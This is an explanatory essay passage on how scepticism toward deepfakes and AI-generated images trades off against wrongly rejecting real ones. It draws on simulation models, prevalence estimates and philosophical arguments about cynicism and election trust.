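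Rejecting real images does so much harm in these examples because there are so many real images. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, make a similar argument about news. They think efforts to improve what the public believes should focus more on helping people accept reliable news, relative to fighting misinformation.

They simulated 1,000 people reading the news, and scored the result by subtracting the share of items that people wrongly accepted from the share that they rightly accepted:

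score = (1 − f) × T − f × M

Based on earlier research, Acerbi and colleagues assumed that 5% of news is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Out of 1,000 news items, people would then reject 380 reliable ones and accept only 15 pieces of misinformation.

In the simulation, raising acceptance of reliable information from 60% to 61% improved the score as much as cutting acceptance of misinformation from 30% to zero. The formula gives a matching rise of about 1.6 points, which is still very small. Even when Acerbi and colleagues assumed that people accepted 90% of misinformation, cutting that to zero improved the score only as much as raising acceptance of reliable information by about four points.

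The score treats every item as equally important, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a few falsehoods do enormous damage. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable report could counter any false one, and would then do as much good as the false one does harm. They also cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect.

The reply is more convincing for written claims than for images. A doctor can correct a false rumour about a vaccine, but if a fake image shows a politician taking a bribe, there is no real event to photograph in response. Most real images in a feed also matter little, so wrongly rejecting one may do almost no harm. If the 190 genuine pictures a viewer doubts are of people's meals, the harm is much smaller than a reader would infer from the table.

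The model is still a good reason to be wary of campaigns that only tell people to be careful. A campaign that reduced belief in misinformation from 30% to 20% would improve the score by half a point. If it also reduced belief in reliable news from 60% to 59%, that drop would lower the score by nearly a full point, and the campaign would do more harm than good. Hoes and colleagues found extra doubt about true claims, so this is a real danger.

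### How common fakes are among images now

The 5% in the model comes from studies that classified news by its source. They counted every story from outlets known for regularly sharing false or very partisan news, but left out people's own posts, group chats and memes, where generated images often circulate. The figure also depends heavily on the definition used. According to the Pulitzer Center, a 2020 paper found that clearly false stories posing as real news made up only 0.15% of what Americans saw, read and heard in the media each day.

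Generated images were once rarer than 5% too. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research based on users' reports, which estimated that fewer than 0.5% of image posts through late 2023 had AI-generated visuals. But the share appears to have grown quickly, at least on political subjects. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study that found about 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 American presidential election were AI-generated.

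Gueorguieva and colleagues also checked 104,562 images from American political campaigns between 2023 and 2025, nearly all of them from X, and flagged 6.1% as AI-generated. This figure is rough at best, because when they tested their detector on 340 images from the earlier study, it missed about a third of the generated ones and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the rest. At that false-positive rate, it would flag about 10% of a collection that contained no generated images.

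In a more recent study, *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They examined 400 posts by hand and judged 43 (11%) to be deepfakes. They counted only posts with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they probably missed some of the best fakes. The deepfakes they found, including some from searches for AI-related words, had a median of 160,000 views.

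None of these figures covers everything people see online, and they measure different things. A campaign poster with a generated background counts as AI-generated, but a viewer who takes the background for a photograph may lose nothing. Still, 5% now looks too low for images of wars, disasters and politicians on social media. If the share is 11%, the viewer in the table benefits from becoming stricter when believing a fake is at least six or seven times as bad as rejecting a real image. If Hany Farid is right that half of widely viewed content is fake, the viewer benefits even when the two mistakes are equally bad.

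The argument from Acerbi and colleagues also weakens as fakes become more common. At the same 30% rate of belief in fakes, eliminating that belief would help as much as raising T by 3.7 points if 11% of images were fake, and by 30 points if half were. Acerbi and colleagues considered that misinformation might spread, but assumed it would spread because people accepted it. Generated images can multiply even if nobody believes them, because attention alone can make them worth producing.

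### Doubting some images more than others

A viewer can be stricter with some images than with others. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 images are fake, but that 41 of the fakes are among 100 images in strangers' posts about wars and politics. The other 900 images, mostly from friends and familiar accounts, include only 9 fakes.

| Where the viewer becomes stricter | Fakes the viewer stops believing | Real images the viewer starts rejecting |
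|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 12.5 | 190 |
| Only with strangers' posts about wars and politics | about 10 | about 12 |

A viewer who is strict with only a tenth of the images gets about four-fifths of the benefit and rejects far fewer real images. The viewer needs to know roughly where fakes are common, but does not need to be better at spotting them by eye.

But the 12 real images this viewer starts rejecting may be unusually important. They could include a bystander's video of soldiers shooting at a crowd, which is much worse to disbelieve than a picture of somebody's lunch. Viewers can reduce this loss by checking such images instead of rejecting them.

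### What constant doubt costs

The rule for believing an image doesn't account for the time it takes to check. Cuihua Shen, who studies online misinformation at UC Davis, said in 2026 that believing what you saw used to be useful because it saved mental effort. She thinks making scepticism the default is inefficient, because it leaves individuals to question everything they see when the problem is "really systemic".

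People who took Pavão's quiz spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image. At that rate, someone who sees 300 images a day would spend roughly 37 minutes a day checking them. They might not gain much from it, since people who took the quiz, which was difficult, did little better than guessing.

A quick look may be enough to spot many fakes. Shen and her colleagues analysed more than 28,000 AI-generated images from Instagram and found that even the most photorealistic ones were unrealistic in some way, such as showing impossible behaviour or an implausible setting. Viewers can notice some of these problems without zooming in. But an image made to deceive people need not show anything strange. The DF26 clips only showed people speaking, and many of the generated ones fooled viewers.

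Shen compares online media to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everyone. If a factory poisoned a town's water, few people would think the best solution was for each household to test its own supply. She wants platforms to reduce the spread of misinformation, but notes that they may profit from the attention it attracts. Governments can also act, but that carries risks too. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods penalises people and platforms that share content deemed false or misleading, and critics say ministers can use it to silence opponents.

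Even if platforms should do most of the checking, viewers have to deal with the feeds they have now. They can save effort by checking an image only when the harm they expect from guessing outweighs the trouble of checking. A video appeal for money is usually worth checking, and a friend's holiday photograph almost never is.

Doubt can also slow a whole community. In *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of 64 people who had to choose between two options. In one of their illustrations, doctors have an old drug that cures half of patients and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse. The doctors share their results and know how many of their colleagues report unreliably, but not which ones.

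Some of the simulated groups believed every report anyway, while others gave every report less weight. Ball and colleagues found that no group could have both the best chance of reaching the right answer and the fastest route to it. When people give each report less weight, they need more reports to become equally confident. For the doctors, this would mean more patients receiving the worse drug in the meantime. Similarly, people who wait for confirmation of every flood video will believe fewer false alarms but leave later when the flood is real.

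### When doubt becomes a habit

Taylor Matthews thinks doubt can also damage a person's character. In *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, Matthews distinguishes a cynical attitude from a cynical trait. Someone who distrusts Facebook's promises about online safety has a cynical attitude, which may be reasonable as long as they would change their mind if the evidence changed. Someone with the trait habitually distrusts any online video that isn't from an established news site or broadcaster, and no longer considers whether a particular one might be worth believing.

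Matthews calls cynicism about videos a vice for three reasons. Cynics may stop wanting to find out what is true, they keep themselves and others from gaining knowledge, and they judge videos badly because they distrust them all equally. The habit is also hard to correct, because cynics avoid the videos that might show them they were wrong.

People are more likely to find out that they trusted a fake than that they dismissed something real. Someone who believes a fake and shares it may soon hear about it from a friend or a fact-checker, but someone who scrolls past a real video, thinking it is fake, will usually never find out. Viewers may therefore become more suspicious than they should be, even if they learn from every mistake they notice.

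Matthews does not measure how many people become cynics in this sense. Single warnings seem to cause only brief doubt, not lasting cynicism. The members of r/RealOrAI, who did become more suspicious, spend their time looking for fakes. Cynicism is a plausible danger for people who constantly read about deepfakes, but nobody has shown that it is common.

As a remedy, Matthews proposes that viewers develop a "digital sensibility", a trained sense of which online material deserves trust. The idea comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that people can train themselves to judge speakers fairly rather than by prejudice. Matthews thinks viewers can likewise learn from experience to notice when a video seems insincere or badly presented, and can partly rely on their gut feelings. More skilled users would flag suspicious material for others and tell them when they were being too sceptical.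 Platforms would also have to flag deepfakes.

Gut feelings are probably the weakest part of this proposal. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, a little practice with feedback did not help people spot fakes. A polished fake may also feel more trustworthy than a shaky recording from a frightened witness. The advice about other people is more promising, because a friend can tell a cynic that a video they doubted was real, which the cynic would otherwise not find out.

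### Whether distrust protects voters

Cavedon-Taylor makes the more unsettling argument that widespread distrust may be protecting elections from deepfakes. Many people had predicted that deepfakes would seriously interfere with elections, but he could find no good evidence that they had. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination used fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked, but DeSantis dropped out about half a year later and endorsed Trump. An analysis of deepfakes in ten other countries' election campaigns that year also concluded that they had little effect.

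Cavedon-Taylor thinks politics contains so much spin, lying and exaggeration that voters are sceptical of everything. Deepfakes can do little harm in these conditions, and people have little reason to make them. He does not think the technology was too weak, because faked voices were already good enough to fool company employees.

If reformers made politicians more honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and deepfakes would then fool more people. More people would also have a reason to make deepfakes. Cavedon-Taylor calls this a "catch-22" for democracies, which can either leave politics dishonest or clean it up and make voters easier to deceive. He presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not a prediction. He counts deepfakes as one reason against reform, which other reasons may outweigh.

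An invented example shows how deepfakes could come to account for a larger share of false beliefs even as the total falls. Suppose voters see 1,000 political items, including 300 false statements by politicians and 20 deepfakes, and believe 40% of each. They then hold 128 false beliefs, only 8 of them from deepfakes. After a successful reform, there are 60 false statements, the number of deepfakes has tripled to 60, and voters believe 70% of each. They now hold 84 false beliefs, half of them from deepfakes.

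In this example, deepfakes do five times as much damage as before, as Cavedon-Taylor fears, but voters are still better off overall. They also believe more of the true things politicians say, which is the main purpose of the reform. Voters would be worse off only if the number of deepfakes rose above about 120.

The argument also assumes that trust would spread from politicians' own statements to anonymous videos about them. Cavedon-Taylor admits he has no evidence for this, but finds it plausible because dishonest politicians are a large part of why voters distrust political information in general. But if voters judge each source separately, they could trust an honest minister's speech more without becoming more likely to believe a stranger's clip of the minister taking a bribe.

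He considers the objection that honest politicians could expose deepfakes themselves, since voters would believe their denials. He replies that probably no politician is credible enough for both supporters and opponents to accept a denial of a convincing video, and that investigating the video would be reasonable anyway. This seems right, but it also supports his critics, because voters who investigate a shocking video of a politician they trust are showing some scepticism. Honest politics might therefore make voters more careful about some fakes.

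Part of his explanation has also become dated. Cavedon-Taylor wrote that making convincing deepfakes took specialist knowledge, and that crude photo edits and memes were much easier ways to mock a politician. Neither is a safe assumption now. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that advertisers have spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 American election cycle, though many of those ads may not be deepfakes. They also report that a candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. He is not an impartial judge of why he lost, but voters' distrust has not stopped campaigns from using AI.

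Cavedon-Taylor does not welcome a public that distrusts every recording either. Most voters never meet their leaders, and hold them to account by watching recordings of what those leaders said and promised. If voters ignored all such recordings, they would never believe a deepfake, but a politician could break a promise and deny having made it.
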